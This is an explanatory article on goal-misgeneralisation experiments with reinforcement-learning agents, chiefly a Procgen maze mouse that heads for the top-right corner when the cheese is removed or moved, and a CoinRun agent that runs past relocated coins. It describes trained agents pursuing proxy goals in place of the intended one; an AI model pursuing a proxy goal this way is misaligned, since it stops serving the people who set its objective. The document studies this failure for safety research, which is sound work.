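# Removing the goal from a trained navigation agent's environment: what its behaviour then shows

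## What is a goal-removal test, and why run one?

In a goal-removal test, researchers train an artificial agent to reach an object, switch off its learning, remove the object from the environment and let the agent run. The object can no longer guide the agent's movements, so any pattern that remains in them is a clue to what else the agent learned in training.

The usual example is a simulated mouse trained in a maze where a piece of cheese always lay in or near the top-right corner. After the mouse has become very good at reaching the cheese, a researcher deletes the cheese from the picture of the maze. Trim and Grayston (2024) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that the mouse still chose "up" with a probability above 80% at the position they examined.

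We cannot tell what the mouse learned from its training score, even a perfect one. Suppose the cheese was in the corner of every training maze. A mouse that had learned to go to the cheese and a mouse that had learned to go to the corner would take the same routes and get the same perfect score, and more training in such mazes would not distinguish them. To tell which rule the mouse learned, we have to test it in a maze where the two rules lead to different places, or where one of them no longer applies.

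### How the mouse learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown the right moves. At every step, the agent receives an observation (for the mouse, a small picture of the maze) and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one attempt, which starts at the starting square and ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or the time limit.

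The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each possible move. The program then picks a move at random according to those probabilities, so the same mouse can take different routes through the same maze on different runs.

Training adjusts the agent to raise its expected return, which is the average total reward with later rewards counting for slightly less. In the mazes discussed below, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a shorter route to the cheese gives a slightly higher return. Cheese worth 10 points counts for about 9.05 if the mouse reaches it after 100 steps.

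The network has two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, and it alone chooses the mouse's moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the mouse's current position. During training, if a move turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that move more probable. After training, researchers freeze the weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network, so nothing that happens to the mouse afterwards changes its policy.

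### The maze and its fifteen networks

The maze comes from Procgen, a set of sixteen game-like environments that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. When the designers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, the agents got further and further and looked competent, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The designers built Procgen with this failure in mind. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 different levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

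In the maze game, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese. Kruskal's algorithm generates mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares by connecting squares without closing a loop. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes the details that matter for testing. Every maze sits on a 25-by-25 grid, and walls fill any space a smaller maze leaves. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Because there are no loops, only one shortest path connects any two squares, so it is easy to tell when the mouse has turned away from the cheese. Reaching the cheese brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

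The network receives the maze as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) notes that this image shows the entire maze at every step, including the cheese, and that the mouse has 500 steps to reach the cheese. The mouse needs no memory for this, and the networks in question have none. In a maze without cheese, the mouse therefore cannot be remembering cheese it saw a moment earlier, and each move depends only on the current image and whatever training fixed in the weights.

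Procgen uses the same fifteen-way controller for all its games, so the network has fifteen outputs, although the mouse has only five distinct options (four directions and standing still). Trim and Grayston count seven outputs that do nothing. The probability of "up" is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that move the mouse up.

In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues changed only this, fixing the cheese in the upper right corner. They also trained networks with a looser restriction, which later researchers reused. Mini and colleagues count fifteen of these. For each n from 1 to 15, network n trained in mazes where the cheese lay on a random free square of the top-right n-by-n region. Every network has 3.5 million weights and trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million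 steps. Mini and colleagues chose the n = 5 network for close study.

### Why the training score leaves the matter open

Varied levels were meant to stop agents from learning the wrong thing. The program varied the walls, which stops agents from memorising routes, but it kept the cheese near the corner, so the variation didn't help separate "cheese" from "corner".

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise. Let $V_{\text{cheese}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ when the cheese pays, and $V_{\text{corner}}(\pi)$ its expected return if the corner paid instead. They call a level non-distinguishing when

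$$\arg\max_{\pi} V_{\text{corner}}(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\text{cheese}}(\pi),$$

that is, when every policy that is best at reaching the corner is also best at reaching the cheese. Such a level gives no training signal against corner-seeking. For the network with n = 1, every training maze is of this kind.

A few exceptions among the training mazes may not help much. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and the two rules produce different behaviour in a fraction α of the training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If one maze in a hundred is an exception, the shortfall is at most 0.01, and real training runs stop near the optimum rather than at it. A corner-seeking mouse is therefore possible, but whether training produces one depends on what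 the network and the training algorithm learn easily.

The n = 5 network is less clear-cut than the story of the two mice. Its cheese could lie on any free square of a 25-square region, which covers the whole maze in the smallest mazes, so a mouse that walked to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. A high training score is therefore evidence against a pure corner rule, but not against a mixture, such as heading up and right until the cheese is close and then turning towards it. Removing the cheese lets us examine one part of such a mixture on its own.

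### Wrong goal or lost skill

"Go to the corner" is a proxy, a feature that coincided with reward in training and that the agent may pursue instead of the target, which is what earned the reward. Pursuing a proxy loses little or no reward in training, but it causes trouble when the agent is out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those it met in training. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. (They also define the term formally, by comparing how well goal-directed and undirected models account for the agent's path.) This can happen even when the reward is correct, as it was in the maze, where only the cheese earned reward.

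An agent in an unfamiliar situation may also stop acting competently, and a test has to distinguish this from pursuit of a wrong goal. Suppose a policy was trained with a fixed start and a fixed target. If the target moves and the policy still walks efficiently to the old spot from wherever it is, it has kept its skill but misgeneralised its goal. If it only memorised one route, it will move at random when its start is changed. Langosco and colleagues use these two cases to check their definition.

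*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a richer example. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not initially know. During training, it could often follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered skilfully around obstacles to follow that partner and repeatedly incurred penalties. It scored worse in this second test than an agent that does nothing, because its skills were intact.

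The same distinction applies when interpreting how a mouse behaves without cheese. If it jitters in a dead end, the unfamiliar image has most likely disrupted the network, and the test reveals little about what the mouse was pursuing before. If it crosses many unfamiliar mazes without wrong turns and ends up in the same region each time, its ability to navigate clearly did not depend on the cheese being there.

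These are toy settings, chosen because a researcher can control everything in them. The wider motive, given in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), is that developers train frontier AI systems in several stages, some explicitly meant to shape the system's values, but there is still no good way to predict from that history how a system will behave in situations that training did not cover.

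### Three tests, and what to write down

In a goal-removal test, the researcher removes the target from the environment, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the frozen agent. In a relocation test, the researcher instead moves the target to a place where it never appeared in training. Langosco and colleagues ran a relocation test when they put the cheese at random spots in the maze.

A structural-change test alters walls, doors, the number of objects or some other feature so that a learned habit no longer helps. In a test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting; the test reversed the ratio. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that navigates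 a grid. The experimenters remove a locked door but leave its key, which no longer has any use.

In a relocation test, the mouse must choose between the cheese and the top-right corner at the decision square, where the paths to them diverge. If it takes the path to the corner, it may have ignored the cheese, or the cheese may have had some influence that was outweighed. A removal test takes away one of the two competing influences, but reward can then no longer be used to grade the result. Every policy earns nothing in a maze without cheese, so all policies are equally good, and the maze is non-distinguishing by the definition of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. For the same reason, removal cannot by itself demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, at least as Shah and colleagues define it, because they require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the test and did not. Showing that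 the mouse passes up cheese it could have had requires a relocation test.

Researchers record three kinds of measurement. The one that needs the least computation is the set of action probabilities at one position, which takes a single pass through the network and doesn't depend on chance. But "up" at one square may mean "towards the corner", "up wherever that leads" or just "out of this corridor". Mini and colleagues partly solve this problem by placing the mouse on every free square in turn and drawing an arrow at each. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of "right" minus that of "left", and its vertical part is the probability of "up" minus that of "down". Together, the arrows map the whole policy in that maze. If researchers draw the map with and without the cheese in the same maze, any differences between the two maps are due to the cheese.

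Whole runs show the combined effect of an agent's move probabilities over dozens of moves. Each move is partly random, so many runs are needed. For their relocation tests, Mini and colleagues sampled one run in each of 10,000 mazes per network. They then excluded mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in its old region, which left 5,239 runs. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects and ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, recording which object the agent reached first, if it reached either within 200 steps. Training is also partly random, so a single network may not be typical. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this with 100 agents that differ only in their random seed. It plots each agent's preference separately from its capability, so that a less capable agent is not mistaken for one with unusual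 preferences.

The third record is the mouse's final location. In a removal test there is no cheese to end the episode, so the run continues until the limit of 500 steps. For the network with n = 1, every successful training episode ended as soon as the mouse entered the corner, so training never rewarded or discouraged anything it might do once there. Because the mouse may stay in the corner or wander off, its location at step 500 is a poorer guide to where it was going than the square it first headed for.

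### Removing the target is not withholding the reward

When a goal-removal test changes the behaviour of a mouse with a frozen policy, the cause is the missing patch of yellow pixels, not the loss of reward. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, but after training neither the actor nor the critic takes it as an input, so the mouse cannot detect that reward has stopped. If an experimenter left the cheese visible but set its reward to zero, the mouse would walk to it exactly as before, even after a thousand mazes.

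Some agents do receive information that they are going wrong. The sphere-visiting agent of Shah and colleagues receives its past reward as part of each observation. In principle, it could have stopped following its guide after the first penalty and explored, but it kept following.

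## What does a maze agent do when its target is removed?

Without cheese, the mouse usually still heads for the top right of the maze. The evidence comes from two projects. Trim and Grayston used a network trained by Langosco and colleagues, drew a few mazes by hand, and recorded the network's move probabilities at one position in each. Their project grew out of a one-term course at the University of Victoria, according to Trim's project page, *N Dimensional Interactive Scatter Plot (ndisp)*, which credits Grayston with the maze tests. Mini and colleagues deleted the cheese from 100 ordinary mazes, mainly to get a baseline for other experiments. The hand-drawn mazes raise more precise questions about what the mouse is doing, some of which the 100 mazes answer more reliably.

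### From fifteen outputs to five moves

The network's raw probabilities are easy to misread because its fifteen outputs are unevenly divided among the mouse's five options. According to an earlier write-up by Mini and colleagues of their work, two of the four directions have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and the remaining seven outputs leave the mouse where it is. Mini and colleagues attribute the duplicates to the architecture that all the games share, which is more plausible than Trim and Grayston's belief that the designers added them to make generalisation harder.

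Adding up the outputs for each move can change which move looks most likely. Suppose a network gives 20% to each of three outputs that move the mouse left, 30% to the only output that moves it up, and 10% to outputs that do nothing. The largest single output is for moving up, but the mouse will go left twice as often, because the outputs for moving left add up to 60%.

The duplicates also affect what counts as a strong preference. If a network gave all fifteen outputs the same probability, the mouse would stand still 47% of the time, move in each direction that has three outputs 20% of the time, and move in each direction that has one output about 7% of the time. The probabilities of 80% and 96% below are far above any of these values, but a substantial chance of standing still is less remarkable.

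### One maze without cheese

In the cheese-free maze, the mouse chose "up" with a probability above 80%. Trim and Grayston say that it had "complete freedom of movement" there, which suggests an open room rather than corridors. In an open room, going up first and going right first are usually equally short routes to the top-right corner. We would therefore expect a high probability of "up" from a mouse that tends to go up, but it is also compatible with a mouse heading for the corner. Trim and Grayston give no probability for the same room with the cheese in place, so we can't tell how much removing it changed the mouse's behaviour.

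Trim and Grayston also drew saliency maps of the maze. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input image, where each pixel's brightness represents how much it contributed to the network's output. A common way to make one is to calculate how much the output would change if the pixel's colour changed slightly. They made some maps for single outputs and others for whole moves, using a weighted sum of the maps for each move's duplicate outputs. They do not name their method, but their reference list includes a page on integrated gradients, a technique that adds up these sensitivities as a blank image gradually changes into the input image.

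The maps were meant to reveal the mouse's learned preference for the corner, but the move probabilities are better evidence of whether it has one. A bright patch on a map shows only that those pixels influence the mouse's move. They may repel the mouse or just help it locate the walls.

### "Up", or towards the corner?

Trim and Grayston noticed that "up" was ambiguous, so they drew another maze to separate the two readings. The mouse could go up or left, and only left brought it closer to the goal. It went left with a probability of 96%.

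This is strong evidence against a fixed preference for "up", at least at that position. It is equally strong evidence against a rule of going up or right wherever possible, since that rule would never pick left over up. The mouse could still have a milder bias. It might follow the walls towards the top right and favour "up" only when several routes are equally good, which would produce both the 80% in the open room and the 96% here.

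Trim and Grayston do not say whether this maze contained cheese, so it is unclear whether the result also supports a preference for the corner. The "goal" in their description could be the corner, which would suit their argument, or the cheese, which is what they usually mean by the word. If there was no cheese, the mouse moved away from the right-hand side of the maze to get to the top right, which takes route-finding. If there was cheese at the end of the left-hand path, the mouse may just have been going to it. If the upward path was a dead end, the mouse may have learned to avoid dead ends, whatever it was looking for.

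### Is the corner a stepping stone to the cheese?

Trim and Grayston put the cheese back for their remaining tests, which are small relocation tests. These help in interpreting the cheese-free result, because a mouse that goes to the corner when there is no cheese might do so only because it has nothing better to go to.

With the cheese at the bottom left, the mouse went right with a probability of 69%. The saliency map was bright around the mouse and over a broad area at the top right, but only faintly so at the cheese. So in this layout, the top-right corner influenced the mouse even when cheese was present. Trim and Grayston also apply the term "goal misgeneralisation" to the cheese-free behaviour, but it fits this test better, because here the mouse turned away from available cheese.

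To test whether the cheese was simply too far away, the researchers placed the mouse at equal distances from the cheese and the top-right boundary. It still moved right, away from the cheese. They don't report the probability of this move, and they describe the saliency map inconsistently, calling the activation near the cheese high and then, a few sentences later, minimal. Still, distance alone is unlikely to explain the preference.

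There was a bright patch at the cheese, but the mouse moved in the opposite direction, so they considered whether the corner might be a subgoal, a place the mouse visits first on its way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should set off for the cheese. They put the mouse in the corner, with the cheese still visible at the bottom left. The probability of "left", which they describe as the way to the cheese, was below 10%, and the probability of "down" was about 51%.

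This is evidence against the subgoal idea, though less clear than they suggest. The cheese was below the mouse as well as to its left, so if the room was open, a step down would also have brought the mouse closer.

A more serious problem for the subgoal idea is that the network has no memory. Suppose the mouse is between the cheese and the corner, and the policy sends it to the corner first. On its way back to the cheese, the mouse reaches the same square and sees the same maze, so the policy sends it to the corner again. In a maze without loops, the mouse can't go around that square, so it could get past it only through a run of improbable moves. In an open room it might return by a different row, but the network has no general way to carry out a plan of the form "first the corner, then the cheese".

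The test in the corner is also hard to explain if the mouse is simply seeking the corner, because we might then expect it to stay there. A mouse in the corner square cannot go up or right, so the missing 39% or more must belong to options that leave it where it is. Its chance of leaving the corner on any given step is therefore between 51% and 61%, and on average it would be gone in about two steps.

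But nothing in its training taught it to stay in the corner. For the n = 1 network, training episodes ended when the mouse reached the corner. If the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region, then whenever the mouse was in the corner and the episode was still running, the cheese was a few squares below it or to its left. That could easily have taught the network to step down from the corner, although it wouldn't explain why "down" is so much more probable than "left".

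Trim also speculates, on the project page, that the network may track the cheese's position only in some cases and otherwise assume the cheese is in the top right. If so, a mouse in a maze without cheese is heading for cheese in its usual place, and it would make the same moves as a mouse drawn to the corner for its own sake.

### How far single readings go

Each of these numbers comes from one position in one maze, so it is weak evidence about other positions or mazes. Trim and Grayston conclude that the mouse consistently moves towards the top-right corner even without a goal, but their evidence from cheese-free mazes comes from one maze, or two if the maze with the 96% result had no cheese.

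An open room is also very unlike the mazes in which the mouse trained. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a follow-up study of the network that Mini and colleagues examined, reports that every training maze was a square with an odd number of cells on each side, open bottom-left and top-right corners, and no loops or closed-off sections. Even a two-by-two patch of bare floor forms a loop, so no training maze contained one. When Trim and Grayston deleted the cheese from an open room, the setting was unfamiliar in two ways, since it lacked both cheese and walls. The mouse's strange preference for "down" in the corner may have more to do with the missing walls than with the cheese.

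It would also help to know which of Langosco and colleagues' networks Trim and Grayston used, but they do not say. In the second half of their paper, they examine the layer in which Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese, and they refer to one of those channels by number. This suggests that they used the same n = 5 network as Mini and colleagues, which was trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 region.

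What their results mean depends on which network they used. Mini and colleagues found that the networks with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region at all. If they used either of those, moving right with cheese at the bottom left would be expected, and there would be no point in asking whether the corner was a stepping stone. The n = 5 network does go to distant cheese in many mazes, so if they used that one, the 69% would be evidence about this particular layout.

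### A hundred mazes without cheese

Mini and colleagues wanted to know how likely the mouse was to travel to each square of a maze. The probability that it walks to a square without a wrong move is the product of the probabilities of the right move at every step. This product shrinks quickly as the path gets longer, even when the mouse is plainly heading towards the square. A mouse that makes the right move 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting ten moves right in a row, and practically no chance of getting fifty right.

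They therefore used the normalised path probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path:

$$P = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_t)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from the starting square to the square of interest, and $p_k$ is the probability that the policy makes the right move at step $k$ of that path. For the starting square, the score is the probability of standing still. A mouse with an 80% chance of making the right move at each step scores 0.8 on a path of any length.

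A high normalised path probability for a square doesn't mean that the mouse is likely to reach it, because a single unlikely move lowers the score much less than it lowers the chance of arriving. Suppose a path has ten steps, and the mouse makes the right move 95% of the time at every step except one junction, where it does so only 5% of the time. The chance that it walks straight to the end is about 3%, but the normalised path probability is 0.71. On a longer path, the junction would affect the score even less.

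Mini and colleagues present a map of a maze for the unmodified policy, with every square coloured by its score. The scores are higher near the path from the bottom left to the top right, which Mini and colleagues take as evidence that the policy tends to go where the cheese used to be. They do not say whether that maze contained cheese.

For a later set of maps, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and calculated the score of every square, first for the unmodified policy and then for versions in which they had altered the network's internal activity. They treated the unmodified policy's scores as a baseline and removed the cheese only to reduce variance, but those scores are the result of a proper goal-removal test. Squares farther from the path to the top-right corner often had lower scores.

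Some of that decline follows from how the score is calculated. If the mouse tends to follow a route for thirty steps before the turn-off to a square two steps away, thirty of the thirty-two probabilities in that square's score come from the preferred route. Scores would fade with distance from any route the mouse favoured. It is more informative that the favoured route leads to the top right in mazes whose walls are all different. In a large maze, that route is likely to include stretches that go left or down, and a mouse that could only go up and right would soon get stuck in a dead end. These maps are therefore better evidence against a purely directional rule than Trim and Grayston's single maze, and we know for certain that the mapped mazes had no cheese.

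Mini and colleagues also left the network unchanged and put cheese on each target square in turn. This drew the mouse towards the target more effectively than any of their changes to the network. So the network that heads for the top right when the maze has no cheese does respond to cheese placed elsewhere.

### Stopping short of the corner

The arrow maps are more useful than a path-probability map for finding where the mouse stops, because on a path-probability map a square the mouse only passes through can score as highly as one where it would stay. The arrow maps show that "the corner" is too precise a description of where the mouse is going.

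In one maze, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse, under its unmodified policy, went to the cheese when it was nearby and otherwise followed a path towards the top right, but stopped short of the corner. In another, it settled towards the bottom right. They note that in certain mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In their earlier write-up, they say they had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the top right, and at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. They came to think that the mouse's goals were richer than any combination of those two.

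It is unclear how often this happens. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that the same network very rarely gets stuck in an unexpected part of the maze. Mini and colleagues give no frequency, so the two accounts may be compatible, especially if the follow-up study counts a mouse that stops near the corner as having reached it.

Those examples also come from mazes that contained cheese. Mini and colleagues drew arrow maps for a few mazes without cheese, but they used them to check the effect of an edit to the network's activity (the "cheese vector") and did not record where the mouse ended up. Trim and Grayston looked only at single moves. Neither team reports the mouse's final location over a large sample of cheese-free runs, which would be easy to collect.

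The n = 5 network may have learned to head for the top-right region and then turn towards the cheese once it was close. This would explain why the mouse stops a few squares from the corner when there is no cheese, since nothing would guide it over the last few squares. But it does not explain why a mouse would settle towards the bottom right, where there was never any cheese during training.

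## What do agents do when the target is moved or the level is changed?

Some agents run past a target that researchers have moved, and others go to it in some levels but not in others. Langosco and colleagues ran the founding experiments, which they first posted in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure" and published at a conference in 2022 under the term "goal misgeneralisation", which they adopted from Shah and colleagues. Their basic test is simple, but it took several further controls to find out what the agents were pursuing.

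### Running past the coin

CoinRun, also from Procgen, is a side-scrolling platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and then moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

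The agent thus passed up a coin it had the skills to get. For comparison, the conference slides of Langosco and colleagues include an agent that could no longer play after they changed the contrast of its image.

### Getting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie on its path. The raw pickup rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent is seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues accounted for this by working out how often an agent would collect the coin if the coin were invisible.

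Making the coin invisible tests goal removal because the coin no longer appears in the image the network receives. The game still awards 10 points when the agent touches the coin's location, so researchers can score the runs. If the agent collects visible coins no more often than invisible ones, seeing the coin does not help the agent reach it.

This comparison only partly supports the usual summary that the agent ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline implies, so the coin seems to have had some effect on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory. They trained ten agents, ran each for 1,000 episodes, and found that the average reward was nearly identical with the coin visible and invisible.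 They concluded that their agents got the coin only by bumping into it. The coin may have affected the two teams' agents to different degrees, but in both cases its effect was small compared with that of the level's end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it 55.50% of the time. With so many levels, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, but the gap doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin, because the agent and the program also differ in skill. An agent that avoids lava and monsters gets further through the level and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation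 and describe a level in which the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Making the coin invisible would have been a better control, because it wouldn't change the agent's skills.

Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent further, using their own method to single out the coin as the goal, and it got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. The ordinary agent's success rate is about a fifth of the way from the random program's rate to that figure.

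Agents in mazes can also pick up objects by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a small maze with no dead ends, an agent on its way to a visible object stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one of two objects first in 80% of runs in that maze may therefore be pursuing only that one, and reaching the other first by accident in the remaining runs.

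### "Go right" or "go to the wall"?

In an ordinary level, an agent that always goes right and an agent that goes to the end wall finish in the same place, because the wall stops both. Moving the coin doesn't help tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues separated the two rules by examining the critic and then changing the wall.

A removal test on the agent's critic compared its estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Although the coin was the only source of reward in training, the critic had learned to estimate reward from something else at the end of the level.

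Langosco and colleagues made saliency maps to find out what influenced the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they say the coin might still matter somewhat. They also couldn't rely on the maps to tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, because buzzsaws, which are a hazard, sometimes seemed to raise it.

Next, they made the end wall passable, so that the agent could walk through it. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or turn back after overshooting. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. If those cases are independent, the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 2.6%. In a typical run, the agent carried on past the spot just left of the wall where the coin usually lay in training, even though the critic's estimate peaked there, at around step 35.

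So the actor and critic, though parts of one network, had learned different proxies from the same training. The critic's proxy was a location, the foot of the end wall, while the actor's was a tendency to move right, wherever that led.

The actor's choices conflict with the estimates of the critic that helped train it, plausibly because training never included a stretch beyond the wall where going right was a mistake. Nearly every step to the right brought the agent closer to the wall, so the critic's estimates rose and the algorithm made "right" more probable. The episode then ended at the coin, so the actor never learned to stop. A rule of always going right would also explain why the agent in Armstrong and colleagues' example kept jumping against a solid wall.

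The passable-wall test rules out the wall as the agent's destination, and it shows that researchers cannot infer an agent's goal from its critic. It does not establish what the destination is, because an agent heading for the far edge of the picture, or for whatever open space lies furthest right, would also have gone through.

### Cheese outside its old region

In the initial maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with cheese in the corner. When they then put the cheese at random spots, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

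The n = 5 network, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right region, behaves less uniformly. Mini and colleagues' relocation tests used 5,239 mazes, each with a decision square where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. This figure includes mazes where the mouse reached the cheese at any time in the run, so it could include some where it first took the path to the corner and later wandered back.

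For a network known as an example of goal misgeneralisation, 71.4% is high. It also means the mouse, with the same frozen weights, reaches the cheese in some mazes and goes past it in others. In one maze that Mini and colleagues picked out, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese but still went to the top right.

Since the program draws each move at random, this might have been luck. The mouse might have had roughly the same chance of getting the cheese in every maze, in which case no feature of a maze would help to predict the outcome. Mini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which fits a formula for the probability of an event:

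$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

$d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Fitting the model to the runs gives the values of $b_0$ to $b_3$. A negative $b_1$ means that the mouse is less likely to get the cheese the further the cheese is from the top-right square. All three distances had negative coefficients.

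Mini and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the mazes and used it to predict the outcome in the other 20%. Over ten such splits, its predictions were right 82.4% of the time on average. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors. The outcome therefore depends on the layout of the maze, though the formula is still wrong for more than one maze in six.

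To see how much each distance contributes, they left them out one at a time:

| Distances used for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |
| Without straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| None (always guess "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The mouse was more likely to turn aside for cheese near the corner, where it always was in training. This wasn't because the cheese was on the mouse's way, since every maze in the sample forced a choice between the cheese and the corner. A maze with cheese near the corner looks more like the training mazes, in which going to the cheese was rewarded. The effect also seems gradual, with no sharp boundary at the edge of the region where cheese appeared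 in training.

### Does it matter how close the cheese looks?

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has attracted the most interest, because it ought to be irrelevant to the mouse's choice. The mouse sees the whole maze at every step and cannot walk through walls. Cheese 20 steps away has the same discounted value whether it lies at the end of a long corridor or just behind the nearest wall, so a mouse that had learned only to collect discounted reward would treat the two cases alike. If the cheese behind the wall attracts it more, the mouse is responding partly to straight-line distance.

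Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, but the evidence is thin. Path length and straight-line distance are closely correlated in these mazes (0.886), so either can stand in for the other in the formula, and leaving out straight-line distance lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a fuller write-up of the statistics, Peli Grietzer, one of the team, rates the evidence for this effect as weak. When Grietzer ran the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not lower accuracy, while the other main findings held up.

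The team also tested thirteen networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, including the n = 5 network again, on about 550 mazes each. Path length and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients in all thirteen. The coefficient for visual closeness was negative in nine, zero in three and slightly positive in one. Visual closeness may well influence some of these networks, but the results are too mixed to support a strong conclusion.

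The evidence for path length is stronger because it includes an experiment as well as correlations. Grietzer and a colleague edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances. These edits reliably made the mouse less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. Looking at that first step also avoids a problem with the run statistics. On a long path the mouse has more chances to stray, so it would reach distant cheese less often even if it set out for it just as readily.

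Such regressions can easily mislead. Earlier in the project, Mini and colleagues included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner. The mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner, the reverse of what they had expected. When they used that distance by itself, the effect changed sign, and the later analysis dismissed it as a statistical artefact.

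### Replacing the target with lookalikes

An agent that follows a target to a new place may be tracking only one of its features, since moving the target doesn't change its appearance. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random spots, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It appeared to have learned to seek the target's colour rather than its shape.

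The follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this comparison. Shrinking the picture to the 64 by 64 pixels that the network receives made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have seemed to prefer yellow partly because it couldn't see the red line. The researchers redrew both objects so they were always visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

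The researchers trained 100 agents with different random seeds. Most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over a red line, and several had no preference. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line. A computer image stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green part of the image, and it will then also go to a green line. Another agent may rely on the red part and prefer the yellow gem to the green line. Both would have scored equally well in training. The agents were largely choosing between parts of the image rather than between colour and shape, and the random seed determined which part they used.

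Tests with many pairs of objects suggest that these preferences are at least orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, based on which objects that agent reached first in some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this, since most of those pairs were new to the agents. In their mazes, however, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, so the yellow gem result is not evidence of a general rule about which features such networks favour.

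### Keys without chests and shields without monsters

An object can also lose its use without being moved. If an agent still goes to it, the agent had learned only that the object was worth having, not what it was for.

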